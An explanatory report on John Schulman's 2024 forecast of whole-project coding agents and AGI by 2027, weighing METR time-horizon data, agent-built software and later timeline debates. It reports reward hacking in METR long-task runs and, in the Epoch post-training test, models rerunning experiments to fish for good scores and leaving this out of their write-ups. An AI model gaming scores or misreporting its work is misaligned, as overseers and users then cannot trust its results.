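# John Schulman's 2024 forecast on AI agents and AGI by 2027

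## What Schulman said in May 2024

John Schulman is an American AI researcher and a cofounder of OpenAI. In May 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that within one or two years AI models might carry out whole coding projects, rather than mostly suggesting how to write a single function, as they did then. He also agreed that it was reasonable to plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving very soon, and said it could be two or three years away. Patel published the conversation under a title that begins "John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)" and ends "plan for 2027 AGI". People still disagree about whether models can do whole projects, whether AGI by 2027 is plausible, and whether the companies trying to build it are ready.

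AGI has no settled definition. In this report, it means AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Schulman did not define the term for Patel. In an earlier interview with Kara Manke of UC Berkeley, he called it "a little bit vague" and suggested defining it as AI that matches or exceeds people "in basically every area", which is a stricter definition than the one used here.

Schulman helped found OpenAI in December 2015, shortly before finishing a PhD at Berkeley, where he had switched from neuroscience to robotics and machine learning. He helped develop PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm for training models by trial and error, and led the work that produced ChatGPT. When he spoke to Patel, he ran OpenAI's post-training team. Soon afterwards he replaced Jan Leike, who had resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment (the work of getting AI systems to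 do what people intend). He moved to the rival lab Anthropic in August 2024 and then to the start-up Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Patel (2026) introduced him as the start-up's chief scientist in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*.

### How a model learns to be an assistant

Schulman's expectations in 2024 came from the part of the training process his own team ran. A language model starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast body of text such as web pages and code. At each point the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts it to raise the logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. Using the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The penalty is only slightly larger if the model gave the right token 50% instead of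 60%, but it is very large if the model gave it one chance in a million. Schulman told Patel that this leaves models well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the tokens a model rates at 30% do come next.

A model that has only been pre-trained can imitate almost any page on the web, in almost any voice, but it is awkward to use. Someone who types in a question may get back several more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

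Post-training is the later training that turns this model into a useful assistant. Some of it uses examples, and surprisingly few can be enough. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi for the user. Schulman recalled that about 30 examples of the model explaining that it could not do such things mostly fixed the problem, even for abilities the examples did not cover.

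Much of the rest is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries things and training adjusts it towards whatever earned a higher score. Unlike a video game, a helpful answer has no obvious score, so OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the assistant to earn higher scores from the reward model. PPO is one way of doing that last step. It limits how much a single round of training can change the model, so that one lucky batch of answers does not skew it. Schulman told Manke that the approach went back to an OpenAI paper on Atari games and simulated robots, led by Paul Christiano. OpenAI's safety team then tried it on summarizing text, and Schulman joined in around the time GPT-3 finished training.

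By the spring of 2024 this work was producing results. Patel mentioned that the current GPT-4 had an Elo score about 100 points above the original's. Elo is a rating system from chess, here computed from people's votes between two models' answers. A gap of 100 points means that people prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training. He thought the models could still improve a lot, because most of the data still trained them to do one step at a time, and he expected OpenAI to start training them on long projects.

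### The dated remarks

Schulman put dates on only a few things, nearly always because Patel pressed him. The windows below count from May 2024.

| What Patel asked | What Schulman answered | Window |
|---|---|---|
| In what way will models be better in five years? | "Even in one or two years" they would do far more involved tasks; "you could imagine having the models carry out a whole coding project" | May 2025 to May 2026 |
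| Shouldn't you be planning for the possibility of AGI very soon? | "I think that would be reasonable." | None |
| What is the plan if AGI comes in the next year or so? | "If AGI came way sooner than expected we would definitely want to be careful" | None; he expected it later than that |
| If AGI does come next year and rivals have it too, what happens? | "I don't think this is going to happen next year"; "It could be two or three years instead." | Perhaps May 2026 to May 2027 |
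| Is it sensible to expect an assistant that works with you on your screen by the end of this year or next? | "I definitely expect things to move in that direction." | End of 2024 to end of 2025, in Patel's wording |
| What is your median timeline for when it replaces your job? | "Maybe five years." | About May 2029 |

Schulman was firmest in his first answer, where he said outright that models would do much more involved work. He gave a whole coding project as an example of what that could look like, though the project he described was fairly modest. The model would take high-level instructions, write the files, test the result, look at the output and perhaps "iterate on that a bit". He did not say how large the project would be, and he did not mention maintaining the code afterwards or working with other programmers. Patel, who estimated that models at the time could stay coherent for about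 five minutes, asked about tasks that take a person an hour, a week and a month, but Schulman gave no dates for those.

### A possibility or a forecast?

Patel asked Schulman what was wrong with expecting, by the following year, a model that works like a human colleague, one you can hand a task to and leave alone. Schulman replied that models had weaknesses besides losing coherence on long tasks, such as struggling to think hard or to pay attention to what people had asked. He doubted that a little more coherence would be enough for AGI, but admitted that he couldn't say exactly which weaknesses would keep a model from being a fully functional colleague. Patel concluded that OpenAI should be planning for early AGI, and Schulman agreed.

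That is a weak claim. Someone who can't name an obstacle to AGI can't rule it out, and AGI would be disruptive enough to deserve a plan even at a one-in-ten chance. A median forecast is a much stronger claim, because it gives the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. All of Schulman's answers about AGI are consistent with a median of early 2027, but they are also consistent with a 15% chance by May 2027 and a 50% chance only by 2031.

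The best clue to what Schulman expected comes about an hour into the interview, when Patel set the fast case aside and asked for his "modal scenario", the course of events he thought most likely over the next few years. Schulman talked about models handling new kinds of input, taking on longer programming projects and helping with scientific research, and about AI spreading through more of the economy. He hoped people would still be directing all of it, with help from AI assistants. He did not mention AGI, although this was the obvious place to do so if he thought it the most likely outcome by 2027.

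However, Patel had asked only about the following year, and Schulman brought up two or three years without prompting when he could have said ten. He agreed when Patel remarked that this was still pretty soon. He presumably knew about work at OpenAI that outsiders could not see. He had also tended to underestimate AI. He told Patel that it had moved faster since GPT-2, in 2019, than he had expected, and he told Manke that ChatGPT's popularity had surprised him. That record gave him reason to take early dates seriously. Still, 2027 looks more like the early end of Schulman's range than the middle of it.

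Schulman's answer about his own job was his only answer to a question that asked for a median. He expected to keep his job as head of post-training until 2029, which at first seems inconsistent with his other answers, in which AGI might arrive by May 2027.

Delays could explain this. Schulman expected mundane barriers, such as whether a model can use the right software or has access to what it needs, to slow things down for a while. He also thought companies might want to keep people in charge of important decisions even once models could make them. Alternatively, his job may be harder than most intellectual work. When Patel asked what might still hold models back, Schulman suggested that human experts have taste and a better feel for ambiguity, which he thought could matter in research. Under the stricter definition he had given Manke, the order could even reverse, because a model might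 do machine-learning research well before it matched people at everything else.

The simplest explanation is that he was answering two different questions. He gave two or three years as how soon AGI could come, and "maybe" five years as his off-the-cuff median for an event roughly as significant. A median of around 2029 for AGI would fit everything he told Patel, though he never gave one.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman*, also took the five years as a median and found a deeper mismatch. Much of Schulman's thinking seemed to him to fit a world in which AI becomes more helpful without becoming much smarter, but someone who expects AI to do his own job in five years can't expect that world to last long. Mowshowitz suspected that Schulman and others at OpenAI were using "a very weak definition of AGI", perhaps partly because some terms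 of the company's deal with Microsoft depended on when OpenAI reached AGI. A weak definition would explain the dates, because AGI in that sense could easily arrive two years before an AI that could run post-training. It would also make "AGI in two or three years" a much less dramatic claim. The interview doesn't settle whether Mowshowitz was right, because Patel never asked Schulman what he meant by AGI.

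### How the remarks hardened

The episode and chapter titles leave out most of this uncertainty. The year 2027 is in the episode's title, but neither man says it in the published transcript. It comes from taking the far end of "two or three years" and dropping the "could". The words "Plan for" do keep some of the original sense. The chapter that contains the exchange is called "Plan for AGI 2025", after Patel's hypothetical about AGI arriving in the next year, which Schulman had said he did not expect.

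One newsletter summarized the interview as "AGI 2027; ASI 2029". ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field of intellectual work. Neither Patel nor Schulman used the term. The 2029 date presumably comes from Schulman's guess that AI would replace him at his job in five years. But a model that could replace a head of post-training would not necessarily be better than the best chemist or lawyer, so the newsletter turned a guess about one job into a date for ASI.

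Schulman later gave a timeline for something close to superintelligence. According to Zhang Yaqi's *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese article on Patel's September 2026 episode, Schulman thought AI might be only three to four years from surpassing top human experts at all the cognitive work people can do on a computer, which would be late 2029 or 2030.

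## Can models now carry out whole projects?

Models can carry out some whole coding projects when the goal is clear and a program can check the result. In February 2026, inside Schulman's window of May 2025 to May 2026, a team of AI agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler in two weeks. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Models are much less dependable on the ordinary work that companies give their staff, and they still fail at many tasks that would take a person only a few hours.

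### Why Schulman expected longer projects

In 2024, Schulman expected easy gains from training models on whole projects rather than single steps, because this kind of training was so new. He expected those gains whether trainers scored only the finished work or every step.

He also expected stronger models to recover better from their mistakes. Something goes wrong in almost any long project, and the models of 2024 tended to get stuck when it did. Schulman thought a strong model could learn how to get back on track from a couple of examples, perhaps ones already in its pre-training data, while a weak model needs a lot of them. When Patel asked for evidence that models generalize like this, Schulman pointed out that a model trained as an assistant only in English also behaves like one in Spanish.

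An agent's ability to recover from mistakes greatly affects how often it finishes long tasks. For example, if an agent has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step and can never recover, it will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. If it recovers from nine in ten mistakes, it will finish the 500-step task about 61% of the time.

### Giving credit to the right step

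Long-horizon RL is reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps. Trainers might ask a model to add a feature to a program, then let it read files, make edits and run the code. An automatic test then scores the result. Training makes every action in a successful attempt slightly more likely and every action in a failed one slightly less likely.

Training a model on whole projects is hard because one score has to cover everything it did. If the model takes 199 sensible actions and ruins the job with one bad edit, training discourages all 200. Over many attempts this averages out, because bad edits occur mostly in failed attempts. But long attempts are slow and expensive, and a model that never succeeds gets no useful signal. Scoring each step gives faster feedback, but someone has to know which steps are good, and the model may learn to take steps that only look good.

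RL methods also often use a discount factor, which makes distant rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for less than 0.01%. Schulman doubted that people plan this way. He thought they probably use the same mental tools to plan for next month as for next year. They describe the goal in words, then do what they can towards it now. If models could do the same, there might be a threshold beyond which they could handle much longer tasks.

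He presented this as a guess. Patel had asked whether each jump to longer tasks would take ten times as much computing power. Schulman expected training on longer tasks to take more, but he doubted that the increase would follow a neat rule.

When Schulman returned to Patel's podcast in September 2026, RL had worked better than most of the industry had expected a year earlier. Zhang reports that a fellow guest, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, credited a stage before RL in which labs train models on large amounts of synthetic reasoning. He thought this took a model about 80% of the way to its final form. He also saw an advantage in RL's single right-or-wrong signal, because training by imitation makes a model match every word of an example, and the incidental words obscure the important parts.

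Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the company Baseten, thought a model might jump from passing a particular task 0.5% of the time to 90%. Averaged over dozens of tasks, such jumps would look like steady progress. This is close to Schulman's 2024 guess, but with many small thresholds instead of one large one. One drawback Schulman mentioned is that models trained this way write with less variety and keep reusing the same themes and character names.

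### Measuring how long a task models can do

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is how long a skilled person needs, so the horizon measures difficulty rather than how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

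METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

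where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half. This is an average over tasks that vary a great deal. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

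Time horizons have grown very quickly. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) lists two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about two hours for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. So by the end of Schulman's window, the best models had about even odds of completing tasks that take a person a day and a half of work, and possibly longer ones.

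Someone making a projection in May 2024 could have started from Patel's estimate of five minutes for the models of the time. A 40-hour work week is 2,400 minutes, or 480 times as long, so reaching it takes about 8.9 doublings. METR first estimated one doubling every seven months, and people often quote four months for recent models. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) measured a doubling time of 130.8 days, or about 4.3 months, for models since 2023. By November 2026 its figure was down to 3.6 months.

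| Time per doubling | Months from five minutes to 40 hours | Date reached, counting from May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 62 | July 2029 |
| 4.3 months | 38 | July 2027 |
| 4 months | 36 | May 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 32 | January 2027 |

Models reached this point earlier than any of these dates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Starting from Patel's rough guess of five minutes in the interview 30 months earlier, that is one doubling every 3.4 months. Starting from ten minutes, it would be one every 3.8 months.

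The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimates are weakest for long tasks, since only 31 of the 228 tasks METR was using in early 2026 take a person eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Most of the human times in the November update are also estimates.

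According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged at least 16% of passing runs on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the model gets the score without doing the job.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AI, while longer tasks get steadily harder. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This looks like a small version of the threshold Schulman had in mind, but it covers only tasks of up to about 30 minutes.

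### A compiler in two weeks

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A whole project has more parts and leaves more decisions to whoever does it. The most useful example from the forecast period is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a chip can run. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes it in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*.

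Carlini had 16 copies of Opus 4.6 work on the same code for two weeks without internet access. They wrote a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000. It can build Linux for three families of chips, along with several other large programs, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. The agents did everything in Schulman's description of a whole coding project, on a far larger scale than he described.

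However, the agents worked in nearly 2,000 sessions, and none worked continuously for the two weeks. The sessions would average under three hours each even if all 16 agents had run around the clock. Each session began with no memory of the earlier ones, so the agents kept notes on their progress and on failed approaches. They could follow longer plans across sessions because they wrote them down in ordinary language, much as Schulman had suggested people do.

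Carlini left the coding to the agents but did a lot of other work himself. He specified parts of the design, gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code, and spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter checks. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bugs when compiling Linux, he had them compile most of its files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with their own. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to lie in that selection. Carlini was still doing the sort of thinking that human engineers often have to do on a project.

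The agents' compiler also had serious gaps. It used GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own assembler and linker, which handle the final steps of compilation, were still buggy. Even with every optimization on, it produced slower code than GCC with all optimizations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but mostly failed, because new features and fixes often broke something else. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison, he compared it to "a competent textbook implementation" that a strong undergraduate team might produce.

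I would still count it as a whole coding project, so Schulman's claim was right.

Compilers suit agents unusually well because programmers have built large collections of tests for them, and GCC can supply a correct answer to compare against. Most projects have neither. The ability was also very new. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's previous model, could write a working compiler but not one that could handle large real programs, and earlier Opus 4 models could barely write a working one.

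Agents have done more since the window closed. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents, working under one researcher, wrote in 11 days. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, and the agents put one into a form that software can verify line by line. This checking gave them even better feedback than Carlini's tests. The same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

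### Ordinary work

The benchmark SWE-bench uses automatic tests to score models' fixes to real problems in open-source software. These tests don't measure how hard the code will be to read and maintain. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months*, the people who maintain such software would reject about half of the fixes that pass, because the code is of poor quality or breaks the project's conventions.

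OpenAI's own records show a similar gap. In November 2026 the company estimated how often agents finish its researchers' tasks without human help, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The March figures fall inside Schulman's window and are far lower than METR's horizons would suggest. Results also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

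Even so, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues that figures like these discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. He looked at how long a task agents can complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports Naam's results as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, while projections from METR's data were 33 and 41 times as high.

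The gap is real, but an 80% standard exaggerates it. If one real task in four is impossible or too vague to complete, even a perfect agent can't reach 80% at any length. At a 50% standard, OpenAI's October figures imply a horizon of roughly two hours, which is much longer than 16 minutes but still far short of a work week.

Results outside programming give the sceptics more support. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In METR's November update, models also did worse on the few tasks that call for research judgment than on coding.

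It is less clear how much agents speed up the people who use them. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 19% in a 2025 METR trial. The tools dated from early 2025, before the period Schulman's forecast covers, so the trial is weak evidence against his claim, but it is better evidence that a model can score well on benchmarks without saving an expert any time.

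Newer models help more than older ones. In a pilot METR describes in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much either model helps overall. Speeding up a script is also the kind of measurable goal that suits models best. Schulman told Patel in September 2026 that although a model can write far more code than a person, it doesn't make its user 100 times more productive, because its weaker judgment and trouble checking its own work still slow people down.

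## Is AGI by 2027 still plausible?

AGI by the end of 2027 is still plausible, though probably less likely than not. An AI colleague that does some jobs well and others badly could easily exist by then. AI that beats the best experts in every field would require AI research to speed up enormously over the next year. Some well-informed people expect that to happen, and evidence published in November 2026 moved others towards their view.

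### What might still be missing

In 2024, Schulman expected that models that could work for long stretches might still lack taste, the ability to handle ambiguity, and access to software and the physical world. He thought they might also have weaknesses he couldn't name.

Agents now use code editors and browsers, so access to software is mostly no longer a problem. Learning to act in the physical world is taking them longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind expects AI in 2027 to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

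Zhang reports that Schulman now expects deciding what we want to be the last thing people do better than AI, even if AI does all the technical work. His example was post-training, which still needs large teams because people have to judge how a model should behave in many different situations.

People seem to discover the weaknesses Schulman couldn't name by using each new model. He told Patel in September 2026 that when a model comes out, people are amazed and declare it AGI, but after about a month it starts to feel dumb. He found it hard to predict how many more times this would happen. The models do get better each time, but anyone who judges them in their first week will keep announcing AGI too early.

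### Which AGI?

The easiest definition of AGI to meet is the AI colleague that Patel described in 2024. None of the models Hong tried, including the best available in November 2026, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so AGI has not arrived even by that definition. But at the current pace, models could improve a lot in a year.

OpenAI's charter sets a higher bar, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Much valuable work is physical, and if nursing, building and cooking count, a robot that has just learned to fold laundry falls far short. If only computer work counts, the definition describes something like Patel's colleague, but considerably better at the job.

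The strictest definition requires AI to beat the best experts in every field, so AI that falls short in even one field fails it. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work. That is harder to achieve than an AI colleague who is useful in one office, but easier than meeting either of the other definitions.

### What forecasters expect

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a coauthor of the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts one of the earliest dates for AGI. He told Patel in November that AI companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably a lot, and current limitations, such as needing far more data than a person does, to disappear fairly quickly. He thinks superintelligence is more likely than not to arrive before 2029.

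Patel has moved most of the way towards this view. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030 and considers 2027 plausible, though at the early end of his range. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

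Schulman himself expects AGI to take a little longer. At the end of the September episode, he and the other two guests, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, gave quick forecasts for three milestones. Zhang reports their forecasts as follows, in years from September 2026.

| Milestone | Schulman | Millidge | O'Neill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote worker that can do complex month-long projects and work with others | About 1, but uneven | 3 | 1 with good software interfaces, 2 through a browser |
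| AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive | 2 | 2 | 5 to 10 |
| AI surpasses top experts at all cognitive work done on a computer | 3 to 4 | About 5 | 5 to 10 |

Schulman's forecast has changed little in two years, unlike Patel's, which moved by years in three months. Schulman's remote worker is close to the colleague Patel described in 2024, and it would arrive around September 2027, a few months after the window Schulman gave for AGI in the first interview. His date for AI surpassing the experts is not long after the date he gave in 2024 for losing his own job.

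Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that models will be superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to make the models "dramatically different in nature". He suspects that researchers who expect AI to surpass them soon are extrapolating from how quickly it has improved at engineering.

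Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. He disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, better AIs use the same chips and data so much more efficiently that they produce still better AIs, and the loop continues until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the timing of the effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organizations change. This is compatible with AGI in 2027, because a model may be able to do a job years before any company reorganizes to use it.

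### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on whether AI can speed up its own development. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

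METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Taken literally, that means Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

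The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. One explanation METR considered is that Anthropic's older scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent gains look larger. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the acceleration may also be limited to well-specified tasks. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

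Still, the result was higher than some close observers had expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If each provided half of the earlier progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for two to three times as fast.

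Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and also computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which gives

rate of algorithmic progress = √(labor × experiment compute)

With the same compute, doubling the rate takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Staff there informally report a speedup of about 12 times. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year.

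If Cotra is right, Anthropic has already reached the tenfold speedup that Schulman put two years away. But squaring magnifies any error. If the overall pace has risen only 1.4 times, the same assumptions mean that algorithms are improving 1.8 times as fast and that labor is up just 3.2 times, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. Self-reports don't help much, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

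The acceleration could also run out. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. An explosion requires that better models do more research, that the extra research produces more progress, and that this progress produces better models. The second step fails if researchers have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them on. Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled without hitting this limit, which rules out the most pessimistic versions of the objection, but the limit could still appear later. Some new algorithms might also work only in larger training runs, and extra labor would not reveal those early.

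METR saw no bottleneck ahead, although Anthropic redacted the details. Erdil gave Patel his 10–20% estimate after METR published, so he evidently did not find its evidence decisive.

### Inventing a training method

It is easier for AI to help researchers than to replace them. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

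*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of whether AI can carry out a whole research project. Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. This is the kind of work Schulman's team did at OpenAI. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

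Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's left them out. A human researcher would have to check all such work, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

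Newer models did better, but the SDPO paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but abandoned it after several bad results. So the models had trouble implementing good ideas as well as coming up with them.

This was one hard task. SDPO is a human idea that worked, and Epoch did not count the human ideas that failed. But Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

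These failures are compatible with METR's findings. An assistant that can do most steps of a project can save its user a lot of time, even if it would ruin the project when left alone. But full automation requires AI to do the remaining steps too. According to Anthropic figures cited by Patel, Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated this to nearly full automation by the end of 2027, though the last quarter of the work could be much harder than the first.

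### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Models improve fastest on tasks where a program can check their answers, because developers can then train them as much as their budgets allow. Forecasters disagree about how much this improvement carries over to work that a program can't check.

Patel treats AI's progress in mathematics as a preview of its progress elsewhere. In 2024, models could barely solve problems from a high-school competition. In the autumn of 2026, one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that the model solved the problem without that ability, and that AI research needs the ability less than mathematics does, because AI companies mostly want a method that works, while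 mathematicians want to understand things.

Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers had already identified its key component, attention, as a way to pass information across long sequences. A model that could draw on the whole literature and work without rest might have produced the design sooner.

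Zhang reports a counterexample from O'Neill. While DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games, Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to train a model to predict text. Getting better at games would never have led to text prediction, because Radford had changed the goal. O'Neill doubts that models can make such leaps.

Schulman recalls that in OpenAI's early days, people suspected that predicting text would never produce intelligence, because the important parts of a text contribute so little to the score that noise would drown them out. Prediction worked anyway, and he now thinks that the most important advances often come from generalization nobody had a good reason to expect, including generalization from checkable tasks to less checkable ones.

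So some of the skill does generalize, and past doubts about this are a poor guide to how much. But Epoch's test counts against Patel's analogy, since the models had a numerical target and still failed. AI research is harder to check than mathematics. A proof checker rejects every bad proof, but a training run can score well by luck, costs money to repeat, and gives a model opportunities to mislead its user. Progress in mathematics may therefore not carry over to AI research as quickly as Patel expects.

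### Learning on the job

The other dispute is about continual learning, which means learning from work while doing it and retaining the lessons. A new employee who learns this way may be slow in the first month and invaluable after a year. A model can read notes from earlier sessions, as the agents that wrote Anthropic's compiler did, but notes capture only part of what a person learns through practice.

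The obvious solution is to keep training the model on its own work. O'Neill described how the coding company Cursor does this with its model, Composer. Every five hours, Cursor tests an updated version on its internal benchmark, releases it if it has improved and discards it otherwise. This works for one product with many users, but teaching a model the habits of a single company through many small updates is harder.

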